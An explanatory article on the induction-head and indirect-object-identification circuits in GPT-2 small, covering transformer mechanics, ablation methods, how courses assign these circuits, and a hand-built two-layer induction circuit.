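# Induction Heads and Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 Small as Teaching Circuits

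## What the two circuits are

The induction circuit and the indirect object identification circuit are detailed explanations of how a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, arrives at particular predictions. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what algorithm a trained network runs by studying its weights and internal values. Researchers at Anthropic described the induction circuit in 2021, in very small models they had trained for study. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley described the indirect object identification circuit, which they found in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

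### Two behaviours

Induction is easiest to see on random text. A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, usually with the preceding space attached. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Neel Nanda, who wrote the TransformerLens interpretability library, runs GPT-2 small on 50 random tokens followed by a second copy of them. He averages the loss (the penalty for giving the true next token a low probability) over ten such sequences. The loss is very high throughout the first copy, because random tokens can't be predicted, and falls steeply just after the halfway point. The model can't predict the first token of the second copy, because nothing before it signals a repeat, but from then on it continues the string. Knowing which English words tend to follow which doesn't help here, so the model must be using the first copy. On ordinary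 text, the same ability continues "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat on the mat", an example from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022).

The second behaviour needs a sentence with two names. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave" and John is its subject, hence the name indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the important positions short labels:

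| Label | Token | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| IO | Mary | 2 | the indirect object, and the right answer |
| S1 | John | 4 | first mention of the subject |
| S2 | John | 10 | second mention of the subject |
| END | to | 14 | last token, where the model predicts the next one |

Position numbers start at 0 with the start-of-text marker that TransformerLens adds. Without the marker, every number drops by one. The labels refer to roles, not word order, so in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", S1 comes before IO. Wang and colleagues used sentences with both orders.

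TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* runs the model on a close variant that starts with "After" instead of "When", names John before Mary, and has John give "a bottle of milk" instead of "a drink". For the next word, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 70.07%, "the" 4.67% and "John" 4.54%. Over 100,000 generated prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average probability of 49% for the correct name. Much of the remaining probability goes to words such as "the" or "them", which also fit the grammar, so the usual score compares only the two names.

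### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which run in parallel, followed by one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). At every token position the model keeps a running vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. It begins as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position, and every head and MLP then adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

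$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right).$$

Much of the later analysis depends on this sum. It lets an analyst split the final vector into one contribution per component. It also means a head in layer 9 can use what a head in layer 2 wrote without any component in between having to pass it on.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. It multiplies the stream $x_i$ at each position $i$ by three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ of 64 numbers each. The attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ is

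$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{64}\right)}.$$

This is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The sum stops at $i$ because a position cannot attend to later tokens. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, brings the result back to 768 numbers, and the head adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

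to the stream at position $i$.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that these formulas split into two parts. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the QK circuit, which determines which positions the head reads from. $W_V$ and $W_O$ matter only through $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions. Heads can have similar QK circuits but different OV circuits. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found some heads that attend from END to "Mary" and raise that name's score, and others that attend in the same way but lower it.

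Papers differ on whether vectors are rows or columns, so Elhage and colleagues write $W_Q^\top W_K$ while Wang and colleagues write $W_Q W_K^\top$. The combined matrix is 768 by 768 in both conventions, so code that transposes it by mistake swaps the query and key sides without raising an error.

An MLP works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function to each, and projects back down to 768. Layer norm rescales the vector to a standard mean and size before each attention block, each MLP and the final readout. Analysts usually treat this as a fixed scaling on any given input.

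At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the last residual vector into one raw score, or logit, for each token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. A softmax converts logits to probabilities, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. In the milk sentence, "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and "John" has 15.35. The difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about 15 times as likely as "John". Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 over their prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

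### Why the first circuit comes from attention-only models

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only transformers, models with the MLPs left out. They trained versions with no layers, one layer and two. Such models are easier to analyse because, layer norm aside, their only non-linear step is the softmax inside each head. If an analyst records the attention patterns on some text and holds them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens, and the whole model multiplies out into a sum. For one layer, with $t_i$ standing for the token at position $i$ and $W_E$ and $W_U$ for the embedding and unembedding,

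$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j.$$

The first term maps a token directly to a prediction of the next token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms gives, for a single head $h$, the effect of every possible attended token on every possible prediction. A student can calculate these effects from the weights without running the model, although the table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries. The expansion fails if the model includes an MLP, because no single matrix can represent the MLP's non-linear function.

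Induction is possible with two layers but not with one, because it depends on composition, in which an earlier head's output changes what a later head does.

The simplification leaves out MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues called this a major weakness of their work. GPT-2 small has MLPs, so researchers studying IOI in it cannot multiply the model out in this way and have to rely mostly on experiments.

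### What counts as a circuit

Draw the model's computation as a graph, with a node for each component and an edge wherever one component's output can reach another's input. A circuit is a subgraph of it that is responsible for some behaviour on a stated set of inputs. (The "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" of a head are a narrower use of the word, for parts of a single node.)

The definition of a circuit includes the stated inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual practice. A task such as "addition" has no formal specification, so researchers use a dataset to represent it, and a circuit passes if the model still behaves the same way on that dataset when they disable everything outside the circuit. For IOI, the dataset consists of 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects, each one token long. A circuit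 that passes on those sentences might do badly on a sentence with three names, but the original claim would still hold because it covers only the dataset. The paper also criticises this practice for assuming that one mechanism serves the whole task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly questions whether each pair of model and task has a single stable circuit.

Researchers also choose the nodes, which can be heads and whole MLPs, single neurons, or features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept). Wang and colleagues used attention heads at particular token positions. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, and in the main experiments they left every MLP, layer norm and embedding running as usual. The circuit explains how information about the names travels through the heads, but much less of what the MLPs do to that information.

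A circuit responsible for one task may also matter for others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two automated methods to identify the most important heads and MLPs for six tasks, including IOI, in five newer models. With one method, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling a different task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits overlapped mainly in their MLPs, which the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small leaves out, so the result does not directly apply to that circuit. It is still a good reason to test a circuit's effect on an unrelated task before calling it the mechanism for the original one.

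### Observing and intervening

An analyst can observe a component during an ordinary run, recording where a head attends or how strongly its output points towards "Mary", or intervene by changing the component's output and running the rest of the model with the change. Observation takes little effort and often suggests the right hypothesis, but it cannot show whether anything later in the model uses what was recorded. Elhage and colleagues give induction heads as an example. An induction head's attention pattern shows which token it copies, but not that the head depends on a second head in an earlier layer, whose own pattern looks unremarkable.

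Ablation, the most common intervention, replaces a component's output to see what gets worse. TransformerLens' main notebook ablates one head in the first layer, which raises the loss on a single sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. (The notebook's text names head 0.7, but the code removes 0.8. Slips like this are common and hard to notice because ablating any head produces a loss value.) The increase shows that the model depends on this head's output for that sentence. It doesn't show what the head computes, and part of the increase may come from the replacement itself.

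Three replacements are in general use.

**Zero ablation** sets the output to zero, as the notebook does. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a roughly constant input, and removing it disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the task. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

**Mean ablation** replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This erases whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Averaging over IOI prompts would be a mistake, because they all repeat a name and the average would preserve that information. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template, which removes the repetition and keeps the grammar.

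**Resample ablation** replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. For example, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* replaces the induction heads' outputs in a two-layer model with the same heads' outputs on other, randomly chosen sequences. The new value is one the model really produces, but it still carries anything the two inputs have in common.

The choice of ablation method can change which circuit is correct. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows this with Tracr, a compiler that turns a hand-written program into transformer weights, so that researchers know the algorithm in advance. In one compiled model, a connection carries only information about token positions. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. Resample ablation substitutes activations from another input with the same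 positions, so the information survives and the circuit can leave the connection out. A circuit's score therefore means little without the ablation method used to compute it.

### The two algorithms

The induction circuit continues text of the form A B ... A with B. A previous token head writes each token's identity into the position after it, so the position holding B also carries a record that A came before it. When A appears again, an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and copies B to the prediction.

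The term "induction head" also has a behavioural definition. For models too large to analyse by hand, Olsson and colleagues counted any head that attends to B and raises B's logit on repeated random tokens, regardless of how it does so. The post *Some common confusion about induction heads* criticizes people for citing the two definitions as if they were one. A head that passes the behavioural test is a good candidate for the mechanism, but showing that it uses the mechanism takes further work.

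Wang and colleagues describe the IOI algorithm in human terms: find all the names so far, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. In the model, heads active at S2 detect that "John" has occurred before, and S-inhibition heads carry that information to END. Name mover heads at END would otherwise attend to both names, but this signal reduces their attention to "John", so they copy "Mary".

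GPT-2 small finds the answer by steering attention, and the largest direct contribution to "Mary" comes from heads that attend to that name. Nanda's exploratory notebook considers another mechanism that could have given the same answers, in which heads bring both names to END and an MLP there deletes the repeated one. The two mechanisms differ in which components contribute directly to the answer.

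Some of the heads that detect the repetition are induction heads. At S2 they attend to the token after S1, as they would on a random string. But here later heads use their output as a signal that John's name has appeared twice and as a pointer to its first position.

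## Why courses teach these two circuits and how they assign them

### From papers to exercises

The group that discovered induction heads also published the first exercises on them. To accompany the 2021 paper, Anthropic's researchers posted a problem set on their Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of web articles. The reader writes out the weights of attention heads by hand. After some warm-up questions, the reader combines two heads that each look one token back to look two tokens back, then builds an induction head by two methods. In the first, an early head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a later head attends one place further along. In the second, the early head is a previous token head. Some models need the second method because their position information never reaches the values, so no head can copy a position. The problem set includes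 solutions and doesn't require running a model.

Olsson and colleagues' 2022 paper gave students a reason to look for induction heads in larger language models and a test, on repeated random tokens, that takes only a few lines of code. Wang and colleagues published the IOI circuit that November. They released their code and a notebook of the key experiments, listed open questions, and invited people to a research sprint at Redwood the following January. In the two-part video *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda went through the paper with three of its authors. He also wrote the TransformerLens notebook on IOI, which uses less rigorous methods than the paper to find suggestive evidence for the circuit quickly.

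Nanda's notebook became the starting point for the exercises at ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a bootcamp that puts its material online for anyone to use. Callum McDougall, who wrote much of this material, then replicated the paper directly, doing most of the work in one weekend. Most of the coding was for path patching, which restricts an intervention to chosen routes between components. Path patching has many variants, so he made the simplest one the first exercise. He often added hints where he had got stuck himself.

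Other courses borrowed from Nanda's notebook. *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024), a chapter written for a course at Northeastern University, links to an IOI notebook modelled on it. Many students therefore learn the circuit through Nanda's choice of prompts and order of steps.

### Why they suit a classroom

IOI's one-token answers are easy to score, and a short program can turn the templates into thousands of prompts. GPT-2 small is free to download and takes up about half a gigabyte, so the experiments run on the modest GPUs available through Google Colab. Beginners can also compare their results with a detailed published answer, which helps when their code runs without errors but gives nonsense.

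Researchers still choose the task for similar reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, cites the one-token answer, the controlled templates, the existing literature and the model's mix of right and wrong answers. It reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, but they counted an answer as correct whenever the model ranked the indirect object above the subject. A stricter rule, such as requiring the right name to rank above every other token, could explain much of the gap. A student whose accuracy differs from a published figure should compare the scoring rules before looking for a bug.

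Induction is even easier to set up, because the first copy of a repeated random string determines the correct predictions for the second, and the same test works on almost any language model.

Teachers also had few alternatives at first. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives both as examples of well understood circuits, alongside a curve-detecting circuit in an image model. In the walkthrough, Nanda called IOI "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model."

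### Why the IOI authors chose the task

Wang and colleagues chose to study a real language model instead of training a toy one. A real model has many behaviours irrelevant to the task, and a toy model would have been easier to understand completely, but lessons from a real one seemed more likely to carry over to larger models. They also wanted evidence that mechanistic interpretability of large language models "wasn't doomed".

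Within that model they looked for a clearly defined, algorithmic task. They thought a task with discrete steps was more likely to produce a circuit with discrete parts than one that relies on loose associations between words, and that a single circuit was more likely to be responsible for most of the behaviour. A task that follows a fixed scheme also makes interventions easier to interpret, because the experimenter can change one fact, such as which name repeats, and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

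Wang and colleagues called this way of choosing a behaviour "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is good. Researchers study behaviours they have already noticed and expect to be able to explain, which favours easy ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that IOI is probably not representative of the behaviours people most want to understand, or of how hard interpretability is in general.

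The warning also applies to induction. Elhage and colleagues chose models that were easy to interpret by leaving out the MLPs, although they didn't pick induction from a list of candidate tasks. A student who completes both exercises has seen the method succeed twice on cases where success was unusually likely, and has learned little about how often it fails on others.

### What three courses ask for

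ARENA teaches through coding exercises. Northeastern University's *Neural Mechanics* (2026), which ran in the spring, is a research course for graduate students. Heidelberg University's *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) was a reading seminar in computational linguistics.

| Course | Induction | IOI | What students produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Exercises in the introduction to TransformerLens | A separate set of exercises | Completed notebooks |
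| Northeastern | A case study in the week on circuits | Main case study of the same week | Weekly results and a research paper |
| Heidelberg | An introductory lecture | A student presentation | Questions on the readings, a presentation and usually a project |

ARENA's IOI exercises start with setting up the model, move through logit attribution, activation patching and path patching, and end with replicating the paper's results, including a bar chart of how much each head in the circuit matters. McDougall tries to end each section with a plot or some model output, because he finds that more satisfying for students than passing a test. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, lists ARENA's material in its *Unit 2*, with induction heads among the core resources and IOI among the optional ones, so students who do only the core work will find induction heads but won't have to replicate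 the larger IOI circuit.

In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, Wang reports spending about eight hours on an induction exercise from another curriculum, mostly working through ARENA's material. Interpretability has grown within ARENA. In 2023, the chapter on transformers and interpretability took eight days of the bootcamp. By August 2026, it was the largest of five chapters, with 12 sets of exercises, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026).

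At Northeastern, IOI is a model for the students' own research. Each team has a PhD student from outside computer science, one or more computer science or machine learning students, and a mentor from the lab of David Bau, who leads the course. The team picks a concept from the PhD student's field and studies how language models encode it. During the term, the team hands in a pitch, plots, a trained probe (a small classifier that reads a concept from a language model's internal values) and drafts. It hands in the finished paper in April.

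Northeastern University's course reaches circuits about halfway through, in *Week 8*, which pairs the IOI case study with an hour-long class exercise on how a model recognises puns. Students first write down which layers they expect to matter, based on their results from earlier weeks. They then run an automated method that ranks attention heads, and test the top five by patching and ablation. Afterwards they discuss whether puns have a clean circuit like IOI's or whether the computation is spread over many components. They aren't given the answer, so the exercise takes them a little beyond well-studied examples. For that week's assignment, students map the pathway for their own concept and explain where and how the model computes it, and why it does so that way.

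In that week's lecture, recorded by Bau Lab (2026), the speaker used "circuit" for a set of connected components and "mechanism" for a plain-English explanation of what they do, though many people use the two words interchangeably. The distinction helps with such assignments because an automated method can give a student a circuit in this sense without a mechanism.

The Heidelberg seminar began with theory. In the second session, *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Riemenschneider, 2024) covered one-layer attention-only models and then induction heads, and ended with review questions such as what a second layer makes possible. Three weeks later, students were scheduled to present the IOI paper, a paper on finding circuits automatically, and a paper that applies statistical tests to the idea of circuits. Pairing a result with a test of it is an easy way to keep students from treating the result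 as settled.

Students in Riemenschneider's seminar submitted two questions or comments on each paper before class. These counted towards participation, which made up 30% of the grade. The presentation made up 40%, and the remaining 30% came from a project of at most eight pages, either a reimplementation of a published method or an original idea. Students could give a second presentation instead of doing the project, so they could complete the course without running any patching experiments.

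### When the answer is public

In his notebook, Nanda asks readers to think about how a transformer might do the task before they run any experiments. He then gives his own reasoning, but admits "I'm cheating somewhat, since I know the answer." He warns against having no hypothesis and against holding on to a wrong one. Students who know the published circuit already have a hypothesis, but they are more likely to hold on to a wrong one because they can easily read a noisy plot as confirming the heads they expect.

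Agreement with a published number can also mislead. The average logit difference on the notebook's eight prompts is 3.552, almost exactly the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues found over a much larger set. But the eight values range from 1.72 to 5.77, which gives their average a standard error of about 0.5, so the close agreement is mostly luck. A student who used eight other prompts could get 3.0 without making a mistake.

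Teaching material also contains mistakes. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), another chapter from the earlier Northeastern course, starts with an informal explanation in which the previous token head finds the earlier copy of a token, but it is the induction head that does this. The *Week 8* notes say that earlier heads steer the name movers by changing their keys, but Wang and colleagues traced the effect mainly to the queries, as Yao and Prakash correctly report. Students could check this using a method explained in the *Week 8* notes, which is to patch the queries, keys and values separately and see which has the largest effect. Assigning that check would teach them more than correcting the sentence would.

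Riemenschneider (2025), in the slides for the seminar's last session, describes the project as an "independent (!) reimplementation" or an original idea, ideally with one script that reproduces the results. Students could use language models for proofreading, plotting and basic coding help, but had to discuss any other use with him first. He suggested that applying a known technique to a new question would probably be fruitful. A new question also makes independence easier to judge, because students have no finished answer to copy.

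### Models that know the circuit by heart

Language models can now supply the IOI answer without doing any experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a research agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six published circuits, including IOI in GPT-2 small, and had it run its own experiments to work out what each component does. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched the human researchers', and the agent did fairly well.

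The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit. It listed heads by layer and number and described their roles. It correctly identified 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 as name movers and listed all four S-inhibition heads. GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing the circuit.

In its recital, Claude listed five duplicate token heads, which detect a repeated name by attending to its earlier copy, but Wang and colleagues list only three. Of the two extra heads, 2.2 is a previous token head and 1.4 isn't in their circuit. Mistakes like these might reveal a copied answer, but a teacher shouldn't rely on them, since later models may well reproduce the list more accurately.

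Memorisation was also hard to spot in the agent's ordinary work. During the analysis, Claude never said it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's vocabulary. Its answers contained errors even though it could recite the circuit. A report in a student's own words, with a few mistakes, is therefore weak evidence that the student did the experiments.

Haklay and colleagues tested how far Claude relied on the experiments by mixing each result it received with a randomly shuffled copy, in proportions from zero to one. Accuracy hardly fell until the shuffled share passed about 0.7, then dropped sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain the performance, because a model that ignored the data would have done equally well on noise. Accuracy may have held up below 0.7 because Claude fell back on memory, or because enough of the real pattern survived the mixing.

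Two other findings matter for grading. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and answered in one go, scored about as well as the agent that designed its own experiments, so comparing their final answers couldn't show how differently they worked. The published answers were also sometimes doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 of another small model, Pythia-160M, a previous token head in its IOI circuit, but on 150 passages of ordinary text the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. A student who noticed this would lose marks if the published answers were used as the answer key.

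### Variations that still test understanding

New sentence templates are the easiest variation to assign. Wang and colleagues suspected that their own templates use slightly different circuits, so a student who changes the wording can investigate whether the circuit changes too.

Changing the model makes a memorised list of heads useless. In the notes to Nanda's walkthrough, Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the IOI paper, suggests GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that appears to do the task by composing MLPs. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a model that uses a recurrent design instead of attention, and found evidence of a bottleneck in layer 39, where a convolution shifts information about names forward by one position. Such a model has no name mover heads, so students have to start again from the behaviour. A model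 with no published IOI analysis would make an even better assignment, provided the teacher first checks that it can do the task.

Students who don't need a language model can use the Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which provide small trained networks whose algorithms the solver has to work out. One network, for example, counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten. New puzzles appear monthly except in summer, following a similar series at ARENA.

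A teacher can also have students write down what they expect before an experiment, and require the report to explain at least one expectation that turned out wrong. Nanda's notebook contains a good example. He was "pretty sure" that a one-layer attention-only model couldn't do IOI, because attending a little to each of two Johns looks the same as attending strongly to one. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained such a model on a symbolic version of the task, and it succeeded with two heads. That version leaves out nearly everything else a language model has to do, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 small could manage with one layer. It does show a gap in Nanda's argument, because a head that attends equally to both Johns and to Mary, and lowers the score of whatever it reads, will lower John's score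 twice as much as Mary's.

The three-step summary of the IOI algorithm can also lead to a failed prediction. If the model outputs whichever name occurs only once, it should do no better than chance when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again. The model then preferred the subject 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. It did worse, as the summary predicts, but chance would have produced an error rate of about 50%. A student who made the prediction beforehand would have to explain why the model still chose the indirect object about three times out of four.

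## Building an induction circuit in a two-layer attention-only model

The sequence A B C A, where the correct next token is B, is about the smallest example of induction. A student can write out all the weights of a two-head circuit for it on one page.

### Why one layer is not enough

A first-layer head computes its queries and keys directly from the embeddings, so its score for attending from the last A to B depends on those two tokens and their positions. The score is the same whether or not A came just before B.

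Induction continues the sequence A B X C A with B, and X B A C A with C. B and C are in the same positions in both sequences, so a first-layer head at the final A gives each of them the same score in both. Swapping A and X can change the total attention B and C receive, but not the ratio between them, so the head can't attend more to B in the first sequence and more to C in the second.

A large enough layer could exploit even that, for instance by devoting separate heads to each position. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve the task. The proof uses communication complexity, which counts the bits that two people must exchange to solve a problem together. Suppose one person holds n tokens that might be the answer, and the other knows which of them follows the earlier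 A. For each head, the first person can send only a weighted sum of values and a total weight. Together, these messages must have room for about n bits, so the product of the number of heads, their width and their numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to n.

As stated, this bound doesn't exclude a one-layer solution at the context length of the models that Elhage and colleagues trained. Those models read at most 2,048 tokens, while twelve heads of width 64 at 16-bit precision give a product of 12,288. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) also points out that bounds of this type never show that a given number of heads must fail at every width and precision. The evidence about real models comes from training them. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers, and the 2024 proof cites an earlier experiment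 in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task and two-layer models were not.

A one-layer model instead learns skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token raises the chance that a particular token follows the current one. With "keep … in mind", a head attends from "in" back to "keep", and its OV circuit turns "keep" into a higher score for "mind". The OV circuit doesn't depend on the attending token, so a head that raises the chance of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the chance of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models' weights.

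Most of the heads examined devoted much of their capacity to copying, which means raising the score of whatever token they attend to. They came closest to induction on names that the tokenizer splits. " Ralph" with a leading space is one token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attended from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predicted "alph". This works because the weights already link these three tokens, so it wouldn't work for random tokens.

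### The circuit by hand

The residual stream has 13 numbers, split into four separate blocks. Three numbers encode the current token (A, B or C), three the previous token, three the predicted next token and four the position. Each block encodes its value as a single 1 with zeros elsewhere. The embedding fills in the current-token and position blocks, and the unembedding reads only the next-token block. The matrices $R_{\text{cur}}$, $R_{\text{prev}}$, $R_{\text{next}}$ and $R_{\text{pos}}$ each read the corresponding block, and their transposes write to it.

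The previous token head, in layer 0, has

$$W_Q = c\,S R_{\text{pos}},\quad W_K = R_{\text{pos}},\quad W_V = R_{\text{cur}},\quad W_O = R_{\text{prev}}^\top.$$

The matrix $S$ turns the code for position $i$ into the code for $i-1$. The query at position 1 is then $c$ times the code for position 0, which matches only the key at position 0. If $c$ is large, nearly all the attention goes there. The value is the token A, and the head writes it into the previous-token block at position 1, next to B.

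The induction head, in layer 1, has

$$W_Q = 5R_{\text{cur}},\quad W_K = R_{\text{prev}},\quad W_V = R_{\text{cur}},\quad W_O = R_{\text{next}}^\top.$$

The factor 5 sets the match score and already allows for the usual division by the square root of the head's width. At the last A, the query is 5 times the code for A. The head compares it with each position's previous-token block:

| Position | Value (current token) | Key (previous token) | Score | Attention |
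|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | empty | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 2 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The attention on B is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+3} = \frac{148.4}{151.4} \approx 0.98.$$

The head therefore writes 0.980 for B, 0.013 for A and 0.007 for C into the next-token block. The key and the value come from the same position, but the key encodes that the previous token was A, while the value encodes that the current token is B.

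If the unembedding passes those three numbers on as logits, the final softmax gives B a probability of only 57%, even though the attention weight is 0.98. Multiplying $W_O$ by 10 raises that probability above 99.9%.

In a literal implementation, the key at position 0 is not empty. There is no earlier token, so the previous token head can attend only to position 0 itself, and it records A as A's own predecessor. The last A then matches positions 0 and 1 equally, and each receives just under half the attention. Adding a start-of-text marker before the first A fixes this, because the marker becomes that A's predecessor. The sequence then has five positions, and the attention on B becomes 0.974.

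A match score of 5 is also too low for longer text. With one match among 1,024 positions, it gives B an attention of only 0.13. Raising that back to 0.98 takes a score of about 10.8.

If A has occurred twice before, followed by a different token each time, the circuit splits its attention equally between those two tokens. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built constructions, defines the task as continuing from the most recent occurrence. To do this, our circuit would also need to prefer recent positions. The *Cookbook* notes that other variants of the task need slightly different solutions. In trained models, induction heads typically spread their attention over the tokens after every earlier occurrence of the current token, according to Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

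### Where the first head's output enters

The induction head gets its key from the previous token head's output, which is called K-composition. One head can feed another in two other ways, and all three are named after the input of the later head that changes. In the table, superscript 0 marks the earlier head and superscript 1 marks the later head. The examples are adapted from Nanda's glossary and use the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in".

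| Type | What the earlier head changes | Product of weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | The query, at the position that attends | $W_{QK}^{1\top}W_{OV}^0$ | "located" makes "in" search for a place |
| K-composition | The key, at the position it attends to | $W_{QK}^1W_{OV}^0$ | "Tower" carries a record that it ends a name |
| V-composition | The content that the later head copies | $W_{OV}^1W_{OV}^0$ | "is in Paris" moves from "Tower" to "in" |

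Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition doesn't change the attention pattern but passes information in two hops, so the pair acts like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. In the first exercise of the problem set on the Transformer Circuits Thread, two previous token heads compose this way, using seven eighths of their capacity to copy from one token back and the remaining eighth to copy from two tokens back.

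The products in the table come from substituting the first layer's output into the second layer's attention score. Leave out positions and all other heads, and suppose the previous token head attends perfectly. After layer 0, the stream at position $j$ is

$$x_j = W_E t_j + W_{OV}^0 W_E\, t_{j-1}.$$

The induction head's score is $x_i^\top W_{QK}^1 x_j$. Since each $x$ has two parts, the score has four terms. One compares the two current tokens, one uses the earlier head's output only in the query, and one uses it on both sides. The fourth is the K-composition term,

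$$t_i^\top\,\underbrace{W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^1\, W_{OV}^0\, W_E}_{M}\; t_{j-1}.$$

$M$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the score from a current token $a$ to any position just after $b$. Induction needs large entries on the diagonal, where $a$ and $b$ are the same token. In the hand-built model, $M$ is 5 times the identity matrix, and the other three terms are zero.

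### Composition scores

In a trained model with many heads, a student needs some way to find pairs that might be composing. Elhage and colleagues used the size of the product relative to the sizes of its factors. For K-composition, this is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^1W_{OV}^0\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^1\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^0\rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The other two types use their own products from the table. The score lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the later head reads from the directions that the earlier head writes to.

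Unrelated heads score above zero because two random subspaces overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score for random matrices of the same shapes. For randomly oriented matrices, the score is about one over the square root of the stream's width, or 0.036 for a width of 768. Perfectly matched heads score below 1, so a student who expects values near 1 will overlook real composition. The two hand-built heads fit together exactly, but their K-composition score is 0.58, against a random baseline of 0.28. Two heads of width 64 that matched exactly, with equal strength in every direction, would score 0.125.

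A high K-composition score shows that two heads could communicate, but not what information passes between them. Changing the 5 in the hand-built induction head to −5 leaves the score at 0.58, although the head now avoids B. Relabeling the tokens so that a query for A matches keys for C also leaves the score unchanged. The score also doesn't measure whether, on real text, the earlier head's attention puts useful information in the directions the later head reads.

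In larger models, even the ranking is unreliable. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that pairs of heads known from experiments to interact didn't reliably score higher than random heads. Singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by strength, gave a much clearer signal, because a head could score very high with one component of another head. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) identifies one reason to be careful with whole-matrix scores. They count overlap along a strong direction more than the same overlap along a weak one.

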